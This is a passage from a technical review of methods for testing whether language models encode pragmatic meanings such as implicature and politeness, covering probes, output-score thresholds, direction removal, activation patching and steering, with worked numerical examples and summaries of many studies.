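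One of the study's examples is also evidence against complete erasure. When Gemma reasoned step by step about a patient with diabetes, it correctly concluded that the patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, with or without the physician's hint. With the hint, however, it then chose an option that listed high bicarbonate.

#### What do the authority vectors contain?

The researchers also measured how the hints moved hidden states at the layer where the wrong answer overtook the right one. For each question q, they calculated

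v_hint(q) = h_physician(q) − h_no hint(q)

v_authority(q) = h_physician(q) − h_first-year student(q)

When a question was asked without a hint, adding that question's own hint vector to the hidden state switched the answer to the suggested letter in 63% to 82% of cases. The average hint vector switched at most 7%, no better than a random vector. Similarly, a question's own authority vector made a junior person's hint nearly as damaging as the physician's, but the average authority vector had almost no effect.

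Joswin and colleagues infer that models have no general direction for trusting an authority. A simpler explanation for the hint result is that each question's own vector encodes the suggested letter. Averaging over questions with different suggested letters would cancel most of that information, so the averaged vector would not identify the suggested answer.

The average vectors still differed by rank. In Gemma, the physician's hint moved hidden states by an average vector of length 61.2, compared with 40.6 to 44.7 for the other three people. The cosine between the physician's and first-year student's vectors was 0.57, while the cosines for neighbouring pairs among the three junior people exceeded 0.93. The pattern was weaker in Qwen, where the physician's vector had a length of 67.8, compared with 57.0 to 61.1 for the others, and the physician–student cosine was 0.85. These results show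 that the hidden states distinguish the physician from the others, but the job titles were in the prompt. They don't show whether the model would interpret an indirect remark differently if it came from a physician.

Models can also defer to each other. In Barkett (2026), *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rated the sentiment of film reviews and could revise their ratings after seeing each other's. The copy labelled a junior trainee moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, while the copy labelled a senior expert and team leader did so in 24%. When the senior label went to a weaker partner, GPT-3.5-turbo, both models deferred about 75% of the time. The study measured behaviour, and the labels may have worked partly as instructions about how to act.

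Deference could also distort a role-swap test. If a manager says "The plan is fine" and the researcher asks whether the plan is fine, a model may answer "yes" because the speaker is a manager, even if it represents the remark as grudging. The researcher should therefore ask what the manager meant.

### Politeness and honorifics

Politeness is separate from rank, since people can be polite to friends and rude to their managers. Joswin, Yu, Wang and their colleagues did not probe for politeness or honorifics, so their results cannot show whether models represent either.

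A probe for polite wording would be easy to build. Chun and colleagues point to the Stanford Politeness Corpus, a 2013 collection of online requests with politeness labels. But a text baseline would probably do well too, and polite wording may not convey goodwill. CEI's examples of strategic politeness include "That's certainly one approach," which sounds courteous but implies criticism. A useful test would put that sentence in one context where the speaker is impressed and another where they are not, then check whether a probe for criticism separates the two.

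The same problem is more obvious with honorifics. In Korean and Japanese, verb endings and forms of address can mark respect or social distance, so a probe could identify a deferential form from a few characters. To test for pragmatic meaning, researchers could keep the honorific the same and change the relationship between the speakers. A form that is routine from an employee to a manager can sound cold or sarcastic between close friends. Native speakers would need to label how each version comes across, and the probe would have to predict those labels.

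## Why would a model encode the right reading and give the wrong answer?

Suppose a model reads Alan and Barb's exchange about the party and answers "no" to the question "Does Barb mean that she is not going?" The model may never have encoded that she was declining. It may have encoded this while processing her reply, but the information never reached the position where it computes its answer. The information may have reached that position but been outweighed by an expectation, such as that people usually accept invitations. Or the model's scores for "yes" and "no" may vary with what Barb means, but a general tendency to answer "no" keeps "no" ahead in either case.

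To tell these failures apart, researchers need a probe, the model's scores for the permitted answers, and its answers to a changed prompt. They also need matched pairs of exchanges that differ in little besides what Barb means.

| What went wrong | Probe | Answer scores | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never encoded the reading | Fails at every layer and token | The same for both exchanges in a pair | Rewording the question doesn't help, but a hint may lead the model to work out the reading |
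| The reading did not get to the answer position | Succeeds on the exchange, fails at the answer position | The same for both exchanges | A reminder next to the question may help |
| An expectation outweighed the reading | Succeeds at the answer position | Differ within a pair, but the expectation decides the answer | Accuracy rises when the topic carries no strong expectation |
| Output bias hid the reading | Succeeds at the answer position | Rank the exchanges well, but nearly all favour one answer | Worked examples or different answer words change many answers at once |

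A simple formula shows how the last two differ. Let m be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", so that it answers "yes" when m is above zero. Suppose that

m = a·s + b·e + c

Suppose a model answers "yes" when m = as + be + c is positive and "no" when it is negative. Here s is 1 if the exchange supports "yes" and −1 if it supports "no", while e is 1 if the model would expect "yes" from the topic alone and −1 if it would expect "no". The numbers a and b are the weights of the reading and the expectation, and c is a constant bias. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0, the model is wrong whenever the expectation conflicts with the exchange. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 4, m is either 5 or 3, so the model always answers "yes". In both cases, m differs by 2a between the two exchanges in a matched pair, because only s changes. If a = 0, the reading has no effect on the scores, and only a probe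 can show whether the model encoded it. Real models may not combine these influences by simple addition.

Villuri and colleagues describe another possibility, in which the reading reaches the answer position but the final step gives it no weight. A probe at that position would succeed even though the scores for a matched pair were the same, as in the two-number example at the start.

Most studies that test these failures directly use factual questions, logic, causal reasoning or mathematics, where the correct answer is easier to establish than what a speaker meant. That makes a failure easier to locate, but these studies can't show how often each failure occurs in pragmatics.

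### Hidden knowledge in factual questions

Orgad and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model's hidden states may encode the correct answer even when the model consistently generates a wrong one. They also tested how well probes and scores based only on the model's output probabilities could predict whether an answer was correct. On trivia questions, the best output score in their main comparison had an AUROC of 0.75 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.79 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The probes reached 0.85 and 0.83, so most of the predictive information was already in the output probabilities.

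The gap was much larger on WinoBias, which tests whether gender stereotypes sway a model's interpretation of pronouns. The probes reached 0.92 and 0.93, while the best output scores were only 0.59 and 0.63. This task is closer to pragmatics because the model has to work out whom a speaker is referring to. But if a model makes most of its mistakes where a sentence conflicts with a stereotype, a probe could predict those mistakes by detecting the conflict, even if the model doesn't encode whom the pronoun refers to.

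The probes also transferred poorly between tasks that require different skills, so a probe for factual errors is unlikely to find misread sarcasm. Villuri and colleagues urge caution about tests in which models write their answers freely, because in their own such test, a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer did at least as well as the probes on new material.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, regarded earlier findings as hints of hidden knowledge and proposed a formal definition. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate

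K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

For example, a question about what Barb means might have one correct reading and four wrong ones. K is 0.5 if the output probabilities rank the correct reading above two of the wrong ones, and 1 if a probe ranks it above all four. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score based on its internal computation has a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities, by more than chance would explain.

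"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three models on about 1,700 questions, such as who someone's spouse is or which company made a product. For each question, the study sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. It then measured K, the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scored higher. A linear probe had a higher K than any of three output scores, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

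One of the output scores was the probability that the model would call a candidate true. A general tendency to say "true" can't have lowered this score's K, because it affects all candidates alike. However, the definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, and the study tried only three. None of the three was fitted to labelled examples, whereas the probe was trained on about 2,000 questions.

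The test also measures recognition rather than retrieval, because the researchers supplied the correct answer and the probe only had to rank it. Similarly, a model might recognise "she is not going" as the best of several interpretations of Barb's reply without ever producing that interpretation. If the prompt contains the correct interpretation, a pragmatic probe of the resulting hidden states can't show that the model had inferred it beforehand.

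### Does information in the text get to the answer?

In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) examined where information is present in a model and where it affects the model's answers. Models from three families judged whether texts were grammatical, contained stereotypes, showed coherent reasoning, fitted common knowledge, or ended with a correct statement about a short story. The researchers put the instruction before or after the text, or replaced it with four worked examples. Separate probes predicted the right judgement from the average hidden state over the text and from the average over the model's output.

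The researchers then compared the accuracy of the probes with the accuracy of the answers across models, tasks and prompts, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The correlation between probe performance and answer accuracy was −0.15 for the text probes and 0.62 for the output probes. Ignoring ties, when two settings are compared, such as the same model on two tasks, the setting with the better probe also had the better answers in about 43% of pairs for the text probes and 81% for the output probes. Waldis and colleagues conclude that instructions mainly affect how a model uses already encoded information to produce an answer.

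A simpler explanation for part of the contrast is that a probe may be able to tell from the hidden states which word the model wrote, normally "yes" or "no". The comparison would then be partly between the model's answer and itself. Consistent with this, the output probes agreed most with the models' answers in early layers, where hidden states still strongly reflect the word at their own position.

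The −0.15 correlation is also across whole settings, so it doesn't mean that information in the text is unrelated to the answer on a particular item. Within each task, the correlations across items were all positive.

| Task | Text probe and answer | Output probe and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Grammar | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Coherent reasoning | 0.21 | 0.53 |
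| Short stories (theory of mind) | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Of the five tasks, the stories are the closest to pragmatics, and on them the output probes predicted answers only slightly better than the text probes did. Even this task may not require much reasoning about minds. In the paper's example, Carter moves a banana to a green basket, and the model's task is to determine whether the banana is there.

#### Blocking attention to the instruction

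Waldis and colleagues also tested the role of the instruction by placing it first and stopping all later tokens from attending to it. Answer accuracy fell by 58 percentage points, but probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points on the text and 3.0 on the output. When they blocked only the text being judged, so that the output could still attend to the instruction, answer accuracy fell by just 4 points.

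The 58-point fall is less informative than it seems. Average accuracy was about 66% with the instruction first, so the fall leaves about 8%, while random "yes" or "no" answers would score about 50%. Most of the replies must therefore have stopped being valid answers, presumably because the model had lost the cues to answer "yes" or "no". Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this loss of formatting cues from a loss of ability to express the judgement.

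Blocking the instruction only from the text avoids most of this problem. The small effect suggests that models can encode much of what they need before they take the task into account. But the effect varied between tasks, with accuracy falling by 13 points on grammar and rising by 6 on the stories.

If the exchange with Barb comes before the question in the prompt, its hidden states cannot depend on the question. A model might work out that Barb is declining only when it processes the words "Does Barb mean that she is not going?" A probe would then fail on the exchange and succeed at the answer position, which would be a normal way to reach the answer. Researchers who find the reading in the exchange but not at the answer position have better evidence that it was lost between the two. The layer gap that Kwon found between reading a sender's wish and steering with it doesn't provide this evidence.

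### When an expectation conflicts with the prompt

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used causal questions whose correct answers contradict common sense. An item may, for example, describe a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such items, linear probes for nine chat models were right at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the hidden states encode the answer the prompt supports, but that the models' stated answers revert to common sense.

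If so, the models should do well on ordinary items, where common sense and the prompt agree, and badly on the reversed ones. But Qwen2.5-7B was right on only 54% of ordinary items and 50% of reversed ones. In terms of the formula, neither the evidence nor the expectation had much effect on its answers. The share of "yes" answers suggests output bias instead. The table gives results for the reversed items, where "yes" is the correct answer 47.5% of the time.

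| Model | Probe correct | Answers correct | Answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 47.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4% | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 50% | 92.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 47.5% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 98.1% | 47.5% | 100% |

Two of the models that Ding and Zhang tested answered "yes" every time and scored 47.5%. The researchers point out that always answering "yes" would give this score, but they treat the balanced labels as evidence that bias doesn't explain the low accuracy. They released the yes and no probabilities for each item, so others can check whether these probabilities still distinguish the items.

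The high probe scores may also come from the format of the questions rather than their causal direction. The probe learned from pairs of questions that ask whether one thing causes another and then the reverse, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that its label is partly confounded with the question's format. They therefore built six kinds of more tightly controlled items, with 24 of each. A probe on Qwen2.5-14B was right on all of them, but so were the model's answers, so there was no gap to explain on the items that give the best evidence that the probe had found the causal relation.

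On the original items, Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% when it had to say whether one thing caused the other, but 98.8% when it chose between two arrows labelled A and B. The correct answer was always "yes" in the first format and A in the second. The model did not choose A regardless of the content, since it scored only about 38% when A stood for "Yes, it causes it" and B for "No". Even so, the researchers should have swapped the arrows to rule out a preference for the first one.

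In another experiment, Ding and Zhang took 42 items that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and replaced the hidden state at the last token with one from an ordinary item the model had answered correctly. This corrected 24 answers (57%), compared with 13 (31%) when the replacement came from a random item. But they replaced the hidden state after the last layer, where it alone determines the next token. Each item therefore received the other item's answer, and the 57% is only how often that answer happened to be right.

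A model may encode the right reading but answer wrongly because its expectation of the usual reading outweighs it. To test for this, researchers need items where the usual reading fits the context and items where it doesn't. "I wouldn't miss it for the world" is usually sincere, so a model that relies on this expectation should do well when Barb, the speaker, loves Paul's parties and badly when she dreads them. Both groups of items need the same balance of "yes" and "no" answers, so that a bias towards one answer can't explain the difference. SimpleToM didn't meet this condition, so GPT-4o's low score on judgement could come from either an expectation about mouldy food or a bias towards one answer.

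Pragmatics also differs from the causal items because expectations are often a legitimate part of the interpretation. Alan could not infer anything from Barb's reply if he didn't expect work to keep people away from parties. An expectation leads to error only when the context gives enough reason to set it aside.

### Recovering an answer by moving the threshold

An invented example shows how output bias can hide a reading that the answer scores contain. A model reads eight exchanges and answers "Does Barb mean that she is not going?" for each. She does mean that in four of them, while in the other four she adds something that leaves her plans open. The margin is again the score for "yes" minus the score for "no".

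| What Barb means | Margins | Right with threshold 0 | Right with threshold 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is not going | 5.2, 4.6, 4.1, 3.3 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| She may still go | 3.6, 2.9, 2.4, 1.8 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Every margin is above zero, so the model answers "yes" all eight times and is right half the time. But in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of one exchange where Barb is not going and one where she is, the margin is higher for the one where she is not, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. If the tester counts an answer as "yes" only when the margin exceeds 3.1, accuracy rises from 50% to 87.5%. This raises the probability required for a "yes" from 50% to about 96%. The correction needs no probe or hidden state, but the threshold has to come from other exchanges, because choosing it on these eight would overstate the gain.

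A tester without labels could use the median margin, 3.45, as the threshold. That gives six right answers out of eight, but it makes sense only if about half of the correct answers are "yes".

#### The model that said "yes" 1,200 times

The September 2026 logic study by Villuri and colleagues found this pattern in a real model. Qwen3-0.6B called all 1,200 conclusions valid, though half were not, while a probe classified 89.8% of them correctly. The margins between the model's "yes" and "no" scores had an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe, but they were centred 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so all of them favoured "yes". A single threshold on these margins, fitted on other types of argument, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, recovering nearly 80% of the probe's gain over the model's answers.

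The probe added even less in larger models. For Qwen3-8B, the margin reached an AUROC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their evidence supports this for yes-or-no logic questions. Gekhman and colleagues found a larger gap on factual questions, using scores that a general bias towards "true" would not affect.

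Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect on Qwen3-0.6B as the new threshold. They moved the centre of the margins to about zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%. The margins largely kept their order (rank correlation 0.79), so the examples seem mainly to have corrected the bias. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy was lower when the centre of the margins was further from zero (rank correlation −0.93). A prompt that improves answers about implicatures might also work by correcting a bias, without helping the model understand the speaker better.

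Some errors in the study had other causes. When the permitted answers were arbitrary symbols, models sometimes matched them to the wrong meanings, and moving a threshold can't correct reversed scores. The range of false conclusions was narrow, and 527 of the 600 in the main test differed from the true conclusion by a change such as adding or removing "not". A baseline that measured word overlap reached an AUROC of 0.759. The probe still reached 0.897 on 73 false conclusions that used virtually the same words as the true ones, which is better evidence that it detected more than wording.

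#### A bias that depends on the wording

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) show how much models' answers can change when the same facts are worded differently. They gave models lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the order of two people. In a second version, they replaced some statements with their converses, such as "Bob is behind Amy". They tested only reasoning about order and examined only the models' answers.

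GPT-4.1 also answered questions that used "left" and "right" instead of "in front of" and "behind". In their original wording, it answered "yes" to 78% of them, although half of the correct answers were "no". Its accuracy was 70.9%, so it was right on about 99% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 43% of the others. Accuracy rose to 83.8% when the questions were reworded. The bias therefore depended on the wording, and a threshold fitted on one version might not suit the other.

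Average accuracy can also hide inconsistent answers. On the longest lists in the main test, with 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original front-and-behind questions correctly, but got both versions right for only 56.8%. On lists of up to that length, GPT-5.4's score rose from 77.1% without reasoning to 99.9% with high reasoning effort. Jiang and Zhai caution that such comparisons don't identify where inside the model a failure occurs.

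Testers can apply the same method to Barb's reply by asking both whether she means she is going and whether she means she is not. A model that always answers "yes" gets exactly one of the two right.

#### Output bias in pragmatic tests

In the implicature study by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B mostly rejected the implicatures, but its probabilities changed when speakers cancelled them, which suggests output bias. To measure how many errors a new threshold would correct, researchers would need items with wrong interpretations as well as items with right ones. Otherwise, a threshold low enough to accept every interpretation would produce a perfect score even if the model understood nothing.

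Correcting for answer bias is harder when a test has many options. CEI has eight emotions, each of which can have its own bias, so the researcher has to fit seven relative adjustments instead of the one needed for two options. A fitted correction could raise accuracy just by favouring a common correct answer such as "surprise". Where annotators disagree, the correction may also fit the model's scores to one group's labelling habits.

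### When the right reading is missing or distorted

Sometimes the probe and the answer both fail because the model has not worked out the information they need. Villuri and colleagues built a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a statement about its final position. The false statements used the true end points of other routes, so the statement alone did not reveal whether it was true. On long routes, the AUROC was only 0.54 for the answer margin and 0.58 for the probe, which suggests that the model had hardly worked out the position. On short routes, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, so the model had encoded information that its answer scores only partly reflected, and changing the threshold could not recover the rest.

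*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which information elsewhere in the prompt seems to distort the encoded judgement. Models had to grade both the reasoning and the final answer of mathematical solutions in which the answer was valid but the reasoning was flawed. Some solutions omitted an essential step or put the steps in the wrong order, and others merely asserted the answer.

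In one solution, a student invokes an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to declare that Jeff has 20 toy trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation that does not appear in the solution. The nine main models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves. On the flawed solutions with valid answers, GPT-5 flagged a problem in 51.6% of cases, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, did so in 83.4%.

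People noticed the flaws in 74.5% of cases, though they saw only a selection of the easier problems. They were close to chance on solutions with a missing step. Some of those labels may be debatable, because people often leave out steps they expect the reader to fill in.

Sun and colleagues trained probes on four open models to test whether the hidden states contained a better judgement than the grades. The probes found some information about whether reasoning was valid, but they did not reliably identify these flawed solutions as invalid. When the researchers replaced the hidden states of the valid final answer with those of an invalid one, both the grades and the probed judgements often changed. Some change in the grades is appropriate, because a grader should mark down a wrong answer. The change in the probed judgements suggests that the final answer affects how the model represents the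 reasoning before it chooses a grade.

This differs from output bias because the probe and the model tend to make the same mistake. Moving the grading threshold would not recover a judgement that the hidden states don't contain. The probe's result also depends on how researchers train it. If the reasoning and answer in each training item were either both right or both wrong, the probe could learn to detect right answers instead of sound reasoning. It would then fail on solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, regardless of what the model encoded.

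A known outcome could distort a pragmatic reading in a similar way. Suppose Barb tells Alan, "I might come," and the story ends with her staying at home. Asked whether Barb meant that she would not come, a model might answer yes because of the ending, even though her words left it open. Researchers could test this by changing only the ending. A probe on the last word of Barb's reply will give the same result for both versions, because the model has not yet processed the ending. If the result of a second probe, placed after the ending, changes with the outcome, the ending has altered the encoded reading. If only the answers change, the model has kept the reading and the outcome has outweighed it.

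## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe may read from a model's hidden states that Barb is not going to the party, even though the model answers that she is. Hidden states also carry information that has no effect on the answer, so this mismatch doesn't show that the model could have used what the probe read. To find out whether an answer depends on what a probe reads, researchers change the hidden states and check whether the answer changes.

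### Information that the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, gave an early demonstration that a probe can detect information that doesn't help a model with its task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed the networks' sentence vectors for the tense of the main verb. Some networks learned from ordinary sentence pairs. Others saw only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help them judge. For one architecture, the probe identified tense correctly 82.9% of the time after ordinary training and 82.8% after past-tense training, compared with 50% for guessing.

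Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was again nearly the same with both kinds of training.

In an artificial task, the networks had to compare the first letters of two strings. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks carried less of this information.

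Sarcasm probably does matter to a language model, because it helps to predict how a conversation will continue. But a model could encode sarcasm for that purpose and still not use it when answering a question about what Barb meant.

### Removing a direction

One causal test deletes the part of the hidden state that the probe reads:

h′ = h − (w·h)w/‖w‖²

In the earlier two-number example, the probe has w = (2, 1), and Barb's original reply has h = (1.5, −0.5). Since w·h = 2.5 and ‖w‖² = 5, the formula subtracts 0.5 × (2, 1) = (1, 0.5), which leaves h′ = (0.5, −1) and makes w·h′ = 0. For the version in which Barb adds that she might be able to leave early, h = (0.25, −0.5) and w·h is already zero, so the formula leaves h unchanged. The probe now gives both versions the same probability, 0.27.

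However, a new probe could still separate the two hidden states, (0.5, −1) and (0.25, −0.5), by the second entry alone. The removal also changed the model's answer scores. The readout in that example used only the second entry, which was −0.5 for both replies before the removal, so both got the same score. For the original reply, that entry is now −1, and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.38 to 0.27. A change in the answer scores after a removal therefore doesn't prove that the answer depended on the distinction the probe had learned.

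In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed leftover information from BERT's last layer by repeating the deletion. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, trained another on what remained, and continued until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

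| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Words right before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

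The result for parts of speech is good evidence that the model uses this information, because removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues draw the same conclusion about grammatical relations, but the evidence there is weaker. The procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random did almost as much damage.

Removing a property can also delete others that correlate with it. To check for this, the researchers gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so in the second case the procedure had removed more than intended.

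A probe could use BERT's representations to identify where phrases start, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy when it could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing the information lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing random directions. BERT may also have used the information in earlier layers.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, random removal hurt the model more than Elazar and colleagues' method did. Mean projection and LEACE, which remove information more precisely, didn't have this problem.

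Many researchers delete only one direction, which is much less informative than repeated removal. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested this on small networks trained for formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a newly trained probe was about as accurate as before in 58 of 60 runs. On two of the tasks, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance when one direction was deleted. With repeated removal, they lost 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, compared with at most 4% for random deletions of the same size. A researcher who stopped after one direction would have wrongly concluded that the networks didn't use the information. Retraining the probe after the deletion catches this mistake by showing that the information is still there.

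The random control must also disturb the model. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), deleting a learned direction at all 80 layers of a model reduced an unwanted behaviour from 21 of 50 replies to 9 on one half of the items, and from 23 to 5 on the other. Deleting a random direction left the behaviour in place but changed the text of 42 of the 50 replies on one half and 44 on the other, so the control did affect the model.

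For pragmatic errors, removing the encoded reading is most useful on items the model gets right, because it can show whether those answers depend on that reading. On a misread item, the answer is already wrong, so researchers should look at the score for the correct answer. If the reading affects that score but an expectation outweighs it, removing the reading should lower the score further. If the model ignores the reading, the score should stay about the same.

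### Patching in a state from another exchange

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run. Suppose a model misreads Barb's reply to an invitation when she says "I have to work" but understands it when she says "I have to decline." The researcher runs the "decline" exchange and saves one layer's hidden state at the last token of Barb's reply, then runs the "work" exchange with the saved state substituted at the same token and layer. If the model now answers that Barb is not going, the later layers can produce the right answer when this state comes from an explicit refusal.

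This points to a problem before the patched layer, but it doesn't show that the original state lacked the right reading. The state may have carried a weaker version of that reading, or the same information in a form the later layers did not use. The patch also brings in everything else about the second exchange, including the word "decline".

The researcher can check that the patch does more than favour "yes" by asking both whether Barb means she is not going and whether she means she is going. The answers should change in opposite directions. A state from "I have to attend" should have the reverse effect, and a state from an unrelated exchange should have little effect. Patching before the question also helps to avoid copying the other run's answer, which happened when Ding and Zhang patched after the last layer.

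The two exchanges in a pair need the same number of tokens so that their positions match. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, built 45 sets of short Python programs this way, for instance by changing "even" to "odd" in a comment so that it contradicted the code. In early layers, patching had the most effect at the changed words. In middle layers it worked at a few other tokens, and in late layers at the end of the prompt. So if patching one token at one layer doesn't change the answer, the information may have moved to other tokens by that layer, or other tokens may also carry enough of it to keep the answer the same.

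Researchers can patch only part of a state, such as its component along a probe's direction, to isolate a feature, but this can mislead them. Jiang describes a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues in which such a patch changed the output as if the feature had changed, but did so through a normally dormant pathway.

### Steering an answer

Steering adds a direction to the model's hidden states, as Kwon did with senders' wishes and Yao and colleagues did with rhetorical questions. The basic control is a set of random directions scaled to the same length, as in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026). But directions of equal length can disturb a model to different degrees, so *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* adjusted the strength of each direction until they all changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

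With that adjustment, the best directions for reading truthfulness and sentiment were not the best for steering. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between the class means. The earlier example with noise shows why this can happen. Logistic regression learned weights close to (1, −1) there, but sarcastic and sincere remarks differ on average by (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) would also lower the second entry, which sarcasm never does. So the model may still use a feature even if steering with the probe's weights fails.

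A null result is more informative if the researcher can show that the intervention affected the output. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* checked that steering had no effect at zero strength, and that its effect grew with strength and lasted about 32 tokens. In small evaluations, all seven methods of choosing a steering direction changed the outputs, but none produced the intended change.

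A positive result shows that adding the direction can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses that direction. In the two-number example, adding (0, 1) raises the probability of "yes" from 0.38 to 0.62, so the model now answers correctly that Barb is not going. But it also answers "yes" when Barb adds that she might be able to leave early, because the direction favours the word "yes" regardless of what Barb means. To detect this, researchers should apply the same vector to both exchanges in a matched pair.

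Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, also found that steering attention heads chosen by probes can make a model's answers more truthful even if those heads aren't special. They used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 heads. Steering those heads with the difference between class means made answers more truthful, and worked much better than steering random heads. But when they trained the edits to be as effective as possible, edits at random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

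*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) likewise found that the locations where causal tracing, a form of patching, had its largest effects did not predict where edits to a model would succeed. So steering at a location can work even if the model doesn't normally use that location for the behaviour.

Steering can also change a wrong answer without producing the right one. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steering towards "unknown" made models decline to answer factual questions more often, but it rarely produced the correct answer, even on questions the model had answered correctly in at least one of five samples.

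### A worked case: metaphor

In *The Geometry of Metaphor* (October 2026), Li, Andersen and Lewis applied patching and steering to non-literal language in open Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models labelled short sentences such as "The book is a puzzle" as literal or metaphoric, judged whether paraphrases of metaphors were apt, and explained what adjectives meant in context. Many of the metaphors are conventional. Dictionaries list the sense of "warm" in "warm welcome", for example, so choosing it requires less inference about the speaker than interpreting Barb's reply does.

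#### Where patching changed the label

Li and colleagues ran the model on pairs of sentences such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry", then copied hidden states from one run into the other, one token and layer at a time, and measured how much the model's preference between the two labels changed. Copying had the most effect at the word that differed, at the end of the sentence (the full stop and the token before it), and at the last token of the prompt. They suggest that the states around the full stop encode whether the sentence is metaphorical.

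Those states could instead encode the label the model is about to give. Each prompt began with four labelled examples in the same format, so the model could start to compute "literal" or "metaphoric" at the full stop, before it reached the request for a label. Patching alone can't distinguish these two possibilities.

#### Learning which directions to replace

To narrow down the relevant part of the state, the researchers used distributed alignment search. This method learns a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix R, and replaces only the part of the state that lies along them:

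h′ = h − RRᵀh + RRᵀh_source

With a single direction of length 1, the replacement swaps h's component along that direction for the other state's component. Training adjusted R to make the replacement reverse the model's label, and left the model's weights unchanged. With 16 or 32 directions, the replacement reversed 64% to 84% of labels on held-out sentences, depending on the model.

The sentences covered eight kinds of adjective, such as those for temperature, taste and texture. Directions learned from all eight kinds generally worked better than directions learned from one, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of a general representation of metaphor. But the general directions were also learned from more examples. In a check on Gemma 2 9B with equal numbers of examples, they were clearly better for five kinds of adjective and clearly worse for two (light and temperature). This supports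 a shared component but doesn't rule out more specialised ones.

R was trained to reverse the label, so it may have found directions that control the words "literal" and "metaphoric" instead of directions for metaphor. The researchers report no comparison with random directions or with a subspace trained on arbitrary labels.

#### Correcting labels and changing explanations

Li and colleagues then steered the models on items they had labelled wrongly. They either added the difference between the average metaphorical and literal states, or replaced the component along the learned directions with its average for the correct label. In a separate test, they steered the models at every token while the models explained an adjective, and another model judged whether the explanation was literal or metaphorical. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the mean difference and the second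 is for the learned directions.

| Model | Wrong labels corrected | Literal explanation became metaphorical | Metaphorical explanation became literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 75% / 86% | 33% / 12% | 25% / 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% / 71% | 44% / 34% | 3% / 9% |
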